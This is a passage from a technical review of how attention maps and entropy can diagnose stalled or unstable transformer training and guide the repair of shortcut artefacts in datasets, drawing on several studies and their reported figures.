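In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer, eight-head transformer to compute 16 output bits from 16 random input bits. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The transformer learned the task in jumps, often one output bit at a time.

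They examined one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000. The loss for one output bit dropped to zero, and the attention entropy of two heads fell in the same window. Both heads had spread their attention roughly evenly before the jump, and afterwards they attended to the three inputs relevant to that bit. Attention spread evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of ln 16, or 2.77 nats, compared with 1.10 nats over three tokens.

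The fall in entropy helped locate the heads that had learned something, but it gave no advance warning, because the loss for that bit fell at the same time. A monitor that averages over the whole model could also miss the fall in entropy, since each head has 16 such rows and most did not change. Models with other seeds learned the output bits in a different order and at different times, so there is no standard curve to compare a new run with.

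Baherwani and colleagues then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs on a harder version of the task, in which each output bit depends on eight of the 16 inputs. The model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but training converged in under 1,000 steps with it. The model could evidently do the calculation once it attended to the right inputs, so the obstacle was finding the attention pattern.

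Attention is the right thing to examine when training stalls in this way. But the bonus gives the model part of the solution, and nobody knows which tokens each head should attend to in ordinary text. These small models also had to learn their attention patterns from scratch, whereas BERT already has useful ones when fine-tuning begins. BERT's stalls came from the optimiser, so a result about one problem may not apply to the other, even though both produce a flat loss curve.

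### From artificial tasks to language models

Baherwani and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of open language models with published copies from many points in pre-training. They used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one test, models had to complete a repeated string of numbers. All the models with 160 million or more parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did.

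For each task, they took the first saved copy of a model that gave the right answer and the copy just before it. They ran the earlier copy with attention maps from the later one in up to 16 heads, chosen for their effect on that example. This recovered most of the improvement in the probability of the correct answer, which is good evidence that the new attention patterns matter for these abilities. But the saved copies are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment can't show whether attention improved before the answers did.

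In early copies, many of the heads with the largest effect were becoming attention sinks, so Baherwani and colleagues excluded any head whose attention to the first token had grown for every position. Someone who monitors entropy would need a similar filter, because a head's entropy falls towards zero when it starts to send all its attention to the first token, whether or not the model has learned anything about the task.

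All this concerns pre-training and simple abilities. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to larger models and more complex abilities, and they did not test fine-tuning on a labelled dataset.

### Does unchanged attention mean that nothing was learned?

A new classifier can learn from information that the [CLS] vector already contains, as in the earlier example of "never". If only the classifier learns, accuracy can rise well above chance while every attention map stays the same.

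Gopalani and Hu produced an extreme version of this. They kept the attention weights and token vectors fixed from a model that had solved the task, and trained the remaining parts from a random start. These parts learned the task much faster than a complete model trained from scratch, with no significant plateau. Attention maps from the start and end of that run would be identical.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes attention somewhere in the model, but attention in BERT's lower layers barely changes even when a run succeeds, so unchanged maps there don't indicate failure. Unchanged maps in every layer would be more unusual, and a reason to check whether the optimiser is updating the weights. Even then, one would need the loss to tell whether the classifier had learned something on its own.

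### Does changed attention mean that the task was learned?

Attention can also change in a run that learns nothing. In the failed BERT runs, most layers changed little, but Mosbach and colleagues report that the top layers "change dramatically" because their gradients remained large. To see how far the damage reached, they restored the pre-trained weights layer by layer from the top and tested how well the model could predict hidden words. Restoring about ten of the 24 layers often recovered this ability. The same was true of successful runs, although they had lost much less of it.

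So in both successful and failed runs, the weights change mainly in the upper layers. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured attention in successful runs. Comparing attention maps before and after fine-tuning might therefore show little change in the lower layers and more in the upper layers, whether or not the run succeeded. This is an inference from the weights, since nobody seems to have published attention maps of stalled BERT runs. The upper layers' maps may differ in a way that would identify a stall.

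If the loss has fallen, the model has learned something, but it may have learned a shortcut such as the overlap rule instead of the task. Attention can change in either case. Accuracy on held-out data can rule out a complete failure to learn, but ruling out the shortcut requires an out-of-distribution test or counterfactual edits.

Even when attention shifts towards the right tokens, the model may not have learned its task. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, the share of correct attention was rising while the model still got most outputs wrong. If attention improves before the loss falls, the maps will for a time look better than the model's answers.

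### A method that left attention almost unchanged

Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025), in *DiffLoRA*, used attention to investigate a method that did worse than they had hoped. DiffLoRA builds on an architecture that computes two attention maps per head and subtracts one from the other:

$$\left(\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^T}{\sqrt d}\right)-\lambda\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^T}{\sqrt d}\right)\right)V$$

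The second map is meant to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens. Suppose the first map gives 0.6 to an attention sink and 0.2 to a relevant word, while the second gives them 0.8 and 0.05. If λ is 0.5, the results are 0.2 and 0.175, so the relevant word gets nearly as much weight as the sink. Models with this design normally need training from scratch. DiffLoRA tries to add the second map to an existing model by training small adapters.

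Misrahi and colleagues applied DiffLoRA to Llama-3.2-1B and compared it with ordinary LoRA on the same data. DiffLoRA did 11 points better on a programming test but worse on most other tasks. On technical support questions answered from retrieved documents, for example, LoRA raised the original model's score from 0.532 to 0.556, while the main DiffLoRA variants lowered it to between 0.34 and 0.41.

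To find out why, they measured how much attention fell on each part of a long text containing a "magic number" for the model to find. DiffLoRA slightly reduced attention to the first token and to the text around the number, as intended, but its overall pattern was similar to ordinary LoRA's. They concluded that the training data could explain the change, and that learning a really different attention mechanism would take much more data.

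The maps are evidence that the method did not do what its designers wanted. They do not explain why it did worse than LoRA, because LoRA had a similar pattern and better scores. A more likely reason, which Misrahi and colleagues found by reading the outputs, is that the fine-tuned model had partly lost its ability to generate coherent text. Most of their general tests are multiple-choice, so this damage hardly affected those scores. Without the LoRA model for comparison, they might have attributed the small shift in attention to the new method.

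### When the loss looks healthy

The loss does not reveal every failure to learn. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a healthy fine-tuning run in which the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps. Mislabelled or malformed data can keep the loss high, but an error in the loss mask, the setting that determines which tokens count towards the loss, is harder to notice. If the mask includes only the prompts, the loss can fall because the model gets better at predicting them, without learning to answer them.

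*What Broke & Why* recommends checking the share of correctly predicted tokens as well as the loss, and letting the model generate text on its own. Attention maps would be a less direct check, because a model that learns to predict prompts may also change its attention in ways that don't look wrong.

Maps are more promising when the fault is in the attention code. In a generative model, any weight on a later token means that the mask has failed, and it shows up immediately above the map's diagonal. *Why Attention Fails* (2025), a classification of faults in attention-based networks, found that 21.9% of the faults specific to attention were silent. It lists nearly uniform attention and excessive concentration on a few tokens among the symptoms visible in maps. Neither proves a fault, because some healthy heads spread their attention widely and others concentrate it on a sink.

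### Is attention an earlier warning than the loss?

Recent attempts to predict failure early have relied mostly on signals other than attention. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) collected over 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B and trained a predictor to estimate each run's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The predictor uses 14 measures of the dataset and ten from the first 100 training steps. The training measures cover the loss, the gradients, how far the weights have moved and how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. None of the selected measures is based on attention.

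On 370 new runs, 95.1% of the predictions were within three percentage points of the true score. Without the 100 training steps, only 49.3% were. The predictor also flagged possible causes of low scores. For one run with a final score of 20.2%, it flagged an unstable loss, many near-duplicate examples and many outliers. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser and cleaned the data, and the score rose to 48.7%. They made these changes together, so the result doesn't show whether the data or the optimiser contributed more to the low score.

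*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can spot failing training runs from logged measurements. The failures include collapsing rewards and jumps in the loss from which the run never recovers, so they differ from BERT's stalls. The models tended to cite the shape of a curve and the size of the gradients when they raised a correct early alarm, and more often cited the run's settings when the alarm was false.

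These results show that early prediction is possible without attention, but not whether attention would improve it. No one seems to have run a controlled test of whether attention or loss reveals a stalled fine-tuning run earlier. Zhang and colleagues' original RTE set-up would suit such a test, because about half the runs fail with the same data and settings. One could record the loss, gradients and attention entropy at every step, fit a separate detector to each measure on some seeds, and test the detectors on other seeds. In the pair of runs that Mosbach and colleagues plotted, the successful run's gradients began to grow after about 70 of roughly 470 steps. Attention would be worth the extra memory only if it separated failed runs from successful ones before then, or did so more reliably.

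## Can attention warn that training is becoming unstable?

Attention looks more useful for unstable runs, in which the loss jumps or diverges, than for stalled ones, because several studies found that attention entropy fell to nearly zero at about the time training broke down. But entropy collapse can serve as a warning only if it comes before the loss jumps and is rare in runs that go well.

### How growing weights sharpen attention

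Attention scores grow with both the queries and the keys, so if training makes the query and key weights each 2.24 times as large, the scores become about five times as large. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 10, 5 and 0, the first token's attention weight rises from 0.67 to 0.993, and the entropy drops from 0.83 to about 0.04 nats.

Attention can't become this sharp unless the scores are far apart. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that if one of N tokens receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the scores z in that row must satisfy

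$$\max_j z_j-\min_j z_j\;\ge\;\ln\frac{(N-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For one token among 1,000 to get 99% of the attention, the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least 11.5.

Most rows of a saturated map pass back almost no gradient through their scores, because a token's weight a changes with its score at a rate of a(1 − a), which is 0.22 at a weight of 0.67 but only 0.007 at 0.993. The exceptions are rows in which two tokens are nearly tied. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1.9, and a training step raises the second to 2.1, the first token's share drops from 52% to 48%. If the scores are 50 times as large, the same relative change takes them from 100 and 95 to 100 and 105, and the first token's share drops from 99.3% to 0.7%. Once scores have grown this much, a step size that was safe earlier in training can switch a head from one token to another.

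### Entropy in runs that break down

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked the entropy of each attention head while training models for images, translation, speech and text. With the usual settings for a Vision Transformer, an image model, the loss oscillated early in training and the entropy dipped sharply at the same time. When they doubled the learning rate, the entropy fell to nearly zero and the run diverged.

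They also proved how low the entropy can go. Their bound uses the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. Let σ be the spectral norm of the combined query and key weights multiplied by that of $XX^\top$, where X is the table of T token vectors. Then the entropy of every row is at least

$$\ln\bigl(1+(T-1)\beta\bigr)+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta},\qquad \beta=e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

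With 100 tokens, the maximum entropy is 4.61 nats. The guaranteed minimum falls from 2.48 when σ is 5 to 0.047 when σ is 10 and 0.000004 when σ is 20. Once the weights are large, a little more growth can nearly eliminate this minimum. A large σ makes collapse possible, but not certain. For example, if every token had a score of 100, σ would be large but attention would still be perfectly even.

Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

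$$\widehat W=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W. The division sets the matrix's maximum stretch to 1, and the learned number γ then scales it. Zhai and colleagues argue that an update from the Adam optimiser has a larger spectral norm in a wider matrix, roughly in proportion to the square root of the width. In an ordinary matrix, four times the width would therefore mean about twice the growth per step. With σReparam, the stretch depends only on γ, whose updates don't grow with the width.

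In an image-classification test, Zhai and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup (an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually). Seven of the eight diverged with the ordinary model. With σReparam all eight converged, even though they had also removed the normalisation layers, which usually help stability. The table shows how depth affected stability in the translation tests, giving the number of runs out of three that diverged or were untrainable. DeepNorm is an existing method that rescales the connections between layers to stabilise deep models.

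| Translation model | Layers in encoder and decoder | Failed without σReparam | Failed with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18 each | 1 | 0 |
| Standard | 50 each | 3 | 0 |
| Standard | 100 each | 3 | 3 |
| DeepNorm | 100 each | 2 | 0 |

The 18-layer model is the clearest case, because its entropy collapsed even though its gradients did not vanish. The deeper standard models had both problems. In the 100-layer DeepNorm model, σReparam stabilised training but lowered the translation score from 29.2 (in the one run that worked) to 28.0.

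### The spread of the scores

Large scores are harmless if they are all alike. Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, therefore focus on the variance of the scores within a row. For N random scores with a small variance s², they show that the expected entropy is about

$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{2N}\,s^2$$

They also measured larger variances, using 200 tokens, for which the maximum entropy is 5.3 nats. For comparison, they used ReLU kernel attention, which sets the negative components of queries and keys to zero, takes their dot products and divides each by the sum of its row. Because there is no exponential, doubling all the queries doubles both the scores and their sum, so the weights stay the same.

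| Standard deviation of the scores | Entropy with softmax | Entropy with ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 5.0 |

Hong and Lee then trained a billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on about two billion tokens. With softmax, the entropy fell gradually while the gradients grew, and the loss ended higher than with the alternatives. ReLU kernel attention stayed stable, as did QK-LayerNorm, which keeps softmax but first scales each query and key to a standard size. GPT-2 Large behaved similarly. However, ReLU attention in that model's first layer stayed almost perfectly even throughout training, which is stable but prevents a head from picking out individual words.

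To explain the large gradients, they use the Frobenius norm of an attention map, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. It is 1 when attention is spread evenly and √N when every row puts all its weight on one token, or about 28 for the 768-token inputs in the Llama run. This norm appears in an upper limit on how much a layer's output can change in response to a change in its input. As with Zhai and colleagues' bound, a higher limit allows large gradients but doesn't guarantee them.

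Hong and Lee also tried σReparam on a tiny transformer with five attention layers and no feed-forward networks or normalisation. Its entropy still collapsed, and across a wide range of learning rates it was nearly as sensitive to the learning rate as ordinary softmax. Sensitivity was 2.18 for σReparam, 2.30 for softmax and 1.14 for QK-LayerNorm (lower is better). They attribute this to softmax, which σReparam leaves in place. A result from such a simplified model doesn't overturn the results on translation, but it does show that σReparam can't guarantee stability.

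### Even maps and peaked maps

Attention can also fail by being too even. In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculate what happens before the first training step, when all the weights are random.

If the query and key weights are very small, all the attention scores are close to zero, so every token attends to all tokens about equally and receives about the same average. For example, three tokens with values of 1, 2 and 6 all get 3. A transformer adds this average to the old values, which gives 4, 5 and 9. The gaps between the tokens are unchanged, but they are smaller relative to the values. After many layers, the tokens may be nearly identical. This is called rank collapse, which means that the token vectors all point in nearly the same direction.

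If the query and key weights are large, the attention scores are far apart and each row's attention falls mostly on a few tokens. The model has learned nothing at this point, so which tokens receive the attention is arbitrary. Rows concentrated on different tokens still produce different outputs, so entropy collapse need not make the token representations alike.

In the limit of very long inputs, Giorlandino and Goldt find a sharp boundary between these two states. For unrelated tokens of standard size, it lies where the standard deviation of the scores reaches

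$$\sqrt{2\ln T}$$

This is about 3.3 for 200 tokens and 3.7 for 1,024. Hong and Lee's measurements fit this fairly well, since the entropy of their 200-token rows was still 3.7 nats at a standard deviation of 2 and almost zero at 8. For inputs of realistic length, the change is more gradual than in the theory.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested their predictions on a 60-layer BERT with random initial weights. The model failed to train when it started in either rank collapse or entropy collapse, but trained from the starting points their theory recommends. The two failures should look different in the training logs because their gradients differ. In rank collapse, the gradients for the query and key weights vanish, so a run is more likely to stall. Zhai and colleagues associate entropy collapse with large gradients.

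The stalled BERT runs also had vanishing gradients, but they started from pre-trained weights, which this theory doesn't cover. Nobody seems to have checked whether the token vectors in those runs had become alike. An even attention map would not be enough to show this, because a head can spread its attention widely while the vectors stay distinct. Measuring the similarity of the vectors directly is a better test.

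### Collapse in a healthy model

Qi, He and colleagues (2025) compared training runs that crashed with runs that succeeded in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*. They made a Vision Transformer's training crash by leaving out the warmup, and tracked 15 quantities in its layers: the spectral norms of six weight matrices and three of their products, the sizes of four sets of normalisation parameters, and the sizes of the token vectors and their gradients. For a GPT model that lacked two of the normalisation parameter sets, they tracked the other 13. They examined the attention maps separately.

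In the crashed run, the spectral norm of the combined query–key matrix grew slowly at first, then shot up to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. The entropy of the attention maps ended at zero. In a successful run, the same norm levelled off at a moderate value.

But Qi and colleagues also found maps with almost no entropy in a model that trained normally, where each token attended only to itself. They call this benign collapse because the layer transforms each token separately. In malignant collapse, the rows concentrate on the same few tokens. If every row puts all its weight on the same token, every token gets the same output, so the map has zero entropy and the tokens become alike. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) also mentions theoretical work showing that entropy collapse and rank collapse can occur together.

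Neither entropy nor Hong and Lee's Frobenius norm can distinguish a map where each token attends only to itself from one where every token attends only to the first token. With 100 tokens, the Frobenius norm is 10 for both maps, but the spectral norm is 1 for the first map and 10 for the second.

Even this doesn't identify every harmless case, because an attention sink also draws many rows to one token in a healthy model like GPT-2. A head's attention may also sharpen because the head has learned something, as in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports low entropy in some layers of both an ordinary transformer and a modified one that performed better.

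Low entropy in one head therefore means little. A more worrying sign would be many previously stable heads losing entropy within a short time while their scores kept growing and their rows converged on the same tokens. This is a reasonable inference from these studies, but none of them tested it as an alarm rule.

Sharp attention may do harm without causing a crash. *Learning Less Is More* argues that upper layers can specialise too early in pre-training, before the lower layers provide useful input. Slowing the growth of the upper layers' query and key weights delays this specialisation.

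### Does collapse cause the instability?

Zhai and colleagues tested this by forcing attention to sharpen. They divided all the attention scores in a Vision Transformer by a temperature, then suddenly lowered it from 1 to 0.1, which made every score ten times as large. When they did this in epoch 10, during warmup, entropy collapsed and training became unstable. When they did it in epoch 50, entropy fell less, and the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. Among the temperatures they tried in epoch 10, those below 0.15 caused instability and those above 0.16 did not.

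They also measured how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. For their optimiser, training should become unstable if the largest curvature exceeds 38 divided by the learning rate, or 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. The early change pushed the curvature over this limit, but the late change did not.

This is better evidence than seeing entropy and loss move together, because only the temperature changed. However, lowering the temperature also makes the gradients that flow back from the attention weights to the scores ten times larger. These larger gradients may have caused the instability, with low entropy as a separate effect of the lower temperature. Zhai and colleagues say it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability.

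Qi and colleagues tried to prevent collapse. Their optimiser lowers the learning rate for a weight matrix whenever an update would be large compared with the matrix itself:

$$\alpha\le\tau\,\frac{\sigma_1(W)}{\sigma_1(\nabla W)}$$

Here α is the learning rate, σ₁ is the spectral norm, ∇W is the optimiser's proposed update before multiplication by α, and τ is a small constant such as 0.004. The limit allowed training without warmup, where the ordinary optimiser crashed. Accuracy on images was 80.6%, compared with 80.2% for the ordinary optimiser with warmup. A small GPT-2 also did about as well. But the limit applies to every weight matrix, so the experiment doesn't show that the query and key matrices were the ones that mattered.

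Whether large attention scores lead to instability can also depend on numerical precision. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) compares training in BF16, a 16-bit number format, with training in 32-bit precision. In BF16, training was stable with 512-token inputs but diverged with inputs of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the scores grew more. In 32-bit precision, training remained much more stable despite very large scores.

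When attention scores are very large, rounding can distort the attention weights. Around 1,000, BF16 can represent only every fourth whole number. Scores of 1,000 and 1,001 should give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, but BF16 stores both as 1,000, so each gets 0.5. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek) derives a limit on such errors that depends on the scale of the scores, the sensitivity of the softmax and the value vectors. Very large scores are therefore not enough on their own to cause a crash, which also depends partly on the hardware's number format.

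Some instability may have little to do with the softmax. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) points out that moving the normalisation layers changes a transformer's stability without changing the softmax. Together, the experiments suggest that sharp attention can contribute to a crash, especially early in training and at low precision, but they don't isolate it as the cause.

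### What to monitor, and how early it warns

A symptom can still be a useful warning if it appears early enough. In Hong and Lee's tiny model, entropy reached zero at the same step as the gradients exploded, which leaves no time to react. Entropy fell slowly in their Llama run, which is more promising. Zhai and colleagues describe entropy collapse and instability as happening together and don't measure any delay between them.

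The largest attention score is an alternative to entropy as a warning sign. *MERIT* (2025) reports that this score rises sharply when GPT models are trained with very large batches and the AdamW optimiser, and that attention then collapses onto single tokens. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) cites earlier work in which the largest score predicted divergence early in training, with a threshold that did not depend on model size.

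The same study comes closest to connecting instability with faults in the data. It trained language models with high learning rates or noisy data and recorded the largest score at step 1,000. Some runs with high learning rates diverged once this score exceeded about 4,000, and some with noisy data diverged above about 1,800. If a run diverges with a largest score of 2,500, these thresholds suggest that noisy data is a more likely cause than a high learning rate.

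This could save a lot of time in a search for the cause, but it shows only that the data are noisy, not which examples are at fault. An artefact such as "never" in MNLI makes the labels easier to predict, so there is no reason to expect it to destabilise training. The thresholds may also not apply to other models. Those that limit their scores may never reach 1,800. According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2, a large language model from 2025, limits its scores with a method called QK-clipping. The earliest divergence in the noisy-data study also occurred at step 1,000, so the measurement gave no advance warning for those runs.

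Entropy has the advantage that it measures concentration directly. It also need not require a stored attention map, because for a row with scores $s_j$ and weights $a_j$

$$H=\ln\sum_j e^{s_j}-\sum_j a_j s_j$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, this is 2.41 − 1.58, or 0.83 as before. FlashAttention already computes the sum of the exponentials as it works through a row, so a modified version could get the entropy by keeping one more running sum. It makes sense to record each head separately and keep the input length the same across measurements.

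### Is there evidence from fine-tuning?

Almost all of these results come from training models from scratch. Zhai and colleagues, Hong and Lee, and Qi and colleagues all watched attention develop from random weights, and Giorlandino and Goldt's theory describes those random weights. Fine-tuning starts with trained attention patterns and usually uses a much lower learning rate and fewer steps. LoRA also restricts how the weights can change. The softmax is the same, so entropy could collapse in fine-tuning too, but nobody seems to have shown how often this happens or whether it precedes a jump in the loss.

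The closest evidence for generative language models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a trained model learns from scores for its own answers. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) finds that this training preserves a wide range of attention entropies instead of collapsing them, and warns against using that range as a proxy for instability. It also associates fragile training with tokens whose attention is widely spread, whereas a monitor for entropy collapse would look for narrowly concentrated attention.

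Xia (2026), in the preprint *Attention Heatmap Drift in a Contrastively Pretrained Vision–Language Model*, measured entropy in ordinary fine-tuning, but in an image model rather than a language model. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed. In 80 runs, Xia fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on satellite photographs or pictures of pets, using full fine-tuning and LoRA, four learning rates and five seeds. On the satellite photographs, full fine-tuning raised the average entropy by 1.8% at the lowest learning rate and lowered it by 4.0% at the highest. LoRA raised it by 0.7% to 1.5%.

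No run came near entropy collapse, so the study can't show whether a collapse would have given warning. It does show that a model can be seriously damaged without a collapse. Before fine-tuning, CLIP correctly classified 60% of the pictures in a separate test without any training on that test. After full fine-tuning on the satellite photographs, the average was 11%, even though average entropy changed by no more than 4% at any learning rate. Runs with higher entropy tended to score better on this test, with correlations of 0.61 for the satellite photographs and 0.90 for the pets. But LoRA runs had both higher entropy and better scores than full fine-tuning, so the correlations may mostly reflect the difference between the two methods.

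## How are the findings used to correct a dataset, and does it work?

A stalled or unstable run usually needs different training settings. A shortcut lowers the loss on the training data, so a new model trained on the same data will probably learn it again. Correcting the data should therefore last longer than correcting one model, as long as the correction doesn't also remove information the task needs. Few such repairs started from attention. Among the studies with measured results, Wang and colleagues and Ren and Xiong began by ranking words by attention, while the other data repair studies below found their cues in other ways. All of them tested models of roughly BERT's size. Nobody seems to have used attention maps from a larger generative model to correct a dataset.

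### One cue from map to repair

Suppose an invented NLI dataset has 1,000 pairs under each of the three labels. Someone reading the attention maps of a classifier fine-tuned on it notices that [CLS] often gives "not" a large weight. The next step is to count. "Not" occurs in 300 pairs, of which 240 are contradictions, 30 are entailments and 30 are neutral. The probability of contradiction is therefore 80% when "not" is present, against a base rate of 33%. If the word had nothing to do with the label, one would expect about 100 contradictions, give or take 8, so chance can't explain the 240. (Negation in MNLI is less lopsided. When Ravuru and Srivastava counted 21 negation words, 53% of the pairs with one in the hypothesis were contradictions.)

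To test whether the model uses this regularity, one rewrites some of the 300 pairs without "not" while keeping the correct label, for example by changing "was not open" to "was closed". If the predicted probability of contradiction stays the same, there is little reason to change the data. If it falls clearly, there are three obvious repairs:

| Repair | Contradictions with "not" | Entailments with "not" | Neutral pairs with "not" | Contradictions among pairs with "not" | Contradictions in the whole dataset |
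|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 30 | 30 | 80% | 33% |
| Delete 210 contradictions | 30 | 30 | 30 | 33% | 28% |
| Mask "not" | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 33% |
| Add 420 counterexamples | 240 | 240 | 240 | 33% | 29% |

Deletion leaves "not" in the same number of pairs under each label, but it also leaves fewer contradictions overall, so "not" is still slightly more common among them. Correcting this means also deleting 210 pairs without "not" from each of the other labels. Deletion also removes useful examples, which is a bigger problem. In many of the deleted pairs, "not" is what makes the sentences contradict each other, and only 30 contradictions with "not" remain for the model to learn this from.

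Masking replaces the word with a placeholder. If the placeholder appears only where "not" used to be, it occurs with each label as often as "not" did, so the artefact remains. Masking many different words weakens this effect. Deleting the word avoids it but makes some labels wrong. For example, "The judge did not sleep" contradicts "The judge slept", but deleting "not" leaves "The judge did sleep", which does not contradict it.

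Adding counterexamples keeps all the original information and shows the model pairs in which "not" goes with other labels, such as "The clerk stayed at home" and "The clerk did not go out". It requires 420 new pairs, and their writers may introduce a new artefact. For example, if the writers put "not" in both sentences of most entailment pairs, the repeated "not" becomes a clue to entailment.

After the repair, researchers fine-tune the model again with several random seeds. A useful control is a model trained after deleting 210 contradictions at random, since any change to the data changes the results somewhat. The out-of-distribution test should contain "not" equally often under all three labels. HANS would be unsuitable here because it tests the overlap rule.

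Accuracy on ordinary held-out data may drop even if the repair works, because those data contain the artefact too. For example, if 10% of pairs contain "not" and 80% of those are contradictions, a model that always guesses "contradiction" for them gets 80% right. If it guesses at random among the three labels after the repair, it gets a third right, and its overall accuracy falls by 4.7 percentage points. A drop in accuracy on the balanced test would be a more serious sign that the repair has removed something useful.

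### What masking achieved

Wang and colleagues masked the words that crowd workers had confirmed as shortcuts. They did this in the training data, in the test texts or in both, and then tested sentiment classifiers on a different kind of review:

| Trained on | Tested on | No masking | Masked in training | Masked in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Kitchen products | 87.43% | 87.72% | 87.76% |
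| Films | Electronics | 84.30% | 84.13% | 83.74% |
| Kitchen products | Films | 71.45% | 72.82% | 72.82% |
| Kitchen products | Electronics | 98.22% | 98.60% | 98.62% |
| Electronics | Films | 73.05% | 74.08% | 74.08% |
| Electronics | Kitchen products | 98.79% | 98.79% | 98.80% |

The largest gain is 1.4 points, and the film classifier did slightly worse on electronics. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

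They also looked at kitchen reviews with shortcut words that the original model had misclassified. Masking in training corrected about a quarter of these (the paper gives 0.24, presumably as a fraction). But accuracy on all the kitchen reviews with shortcut words stayed at 99.15%, so the new model must have made about as many new errors as it corrected. Retraining on the unchanged data would probably also correct some of the original model's errors.

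The effect was larger on the biographies of surgeons and physicians, where gender predicts occupation:

| Where the words were masked | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Difference | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.0% | 99.5% | 5.5 | 97.5% |
| Test texts only | 92.3% | 96.4% | 4.1 | 94.8% |
| Training data only | 93.3% | 92.4% | 0.9 | 92.7% |
| Both | 94.5% | 99.1% | 4.6 | 97.3% |

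Masking the training data nearly closed the accuracy gap between men and women, which Wang and colleagues count as a gain in fairness. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell by seven points for women and did not rise for men. Part of that fall may have occurred because the test texts contained words like "she", which the model had not seen during fine-tuning.

When the words were missing from both the training data and the test texts, accuracy and the gap were almost the same as before the repair. The model evidently found enough information elsewhere. This could be legitimate medical vocabulary or a second artefact that also hints at gender, but we can't tell which from these figures. A test set with equal numbers of male and female surgeons, and of male and female physicians, would help to distinguish the two.

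These repairs did not require attention weights. Wang and colleagues also ran their search with integrated gradients instead. Human judges confirmed 34% of the resulting top 50 words for films and 60% for restaurants, compared with 32% and 56% when the search used attention.

### Balanced groups and reweighted examples

Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules that UNMASK had verified to correct the training of BERT and RoBERTa. For each rule, they divided the training data by label and by whether the rule applies, then drew the same number of examples from each group. The invented dataset has six such groups for "not": 240, 30 and 30 pairs with the word, and 760, 970 and 970 without it. Since the smallest groups have 30 pairs each, the balanced set would contain only 180 of the 3,000 pairs.

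That is too little data to train a whole model, but it may be enough to correct the final classifier. Deep feature reweighting first trains the model on all the data, then freezes everything except the final classifier and retrains that classifier on the balanced set. If the frozen part of the model represents both the artefact and the legitimate evidence, the retrained classifier can give the artefact less weight.

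This worked on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. This is the lowest accuracy in any of 16 groups, each containing either toxic or harmless comments that mention one of eight identities. An earlier study of the same method reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the small difference means little, but UNMASK's automatic rules did about as well as the human labels. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

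To test whether the rules mattered, Ravuru and Srivastava also formed groups from the ten single words most strongly associated with a label. With BERT and the same retraining method, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, or 68.2% if the words first had to pass UNMASK's statistical tests. A different correction method reversed the order, with 69.3% for the single words and 66.0% for UNMASK's rules. With that method, the rules made BERT wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about all eight identities but miss more toxic ones.

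On MNLI, retraining the classifier on balanced groups did not help. BERT lost 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy and didn't become more robust. The largest improvement on HANS, 12.58 points, came from a product of experts, which changes how much each example contributes to training. A small model sees only which rules apply to a pair, b(x), and predicts the label from them. During training, its probabilities are multiplied by those of the main model:

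$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(y\mid b(x))$$

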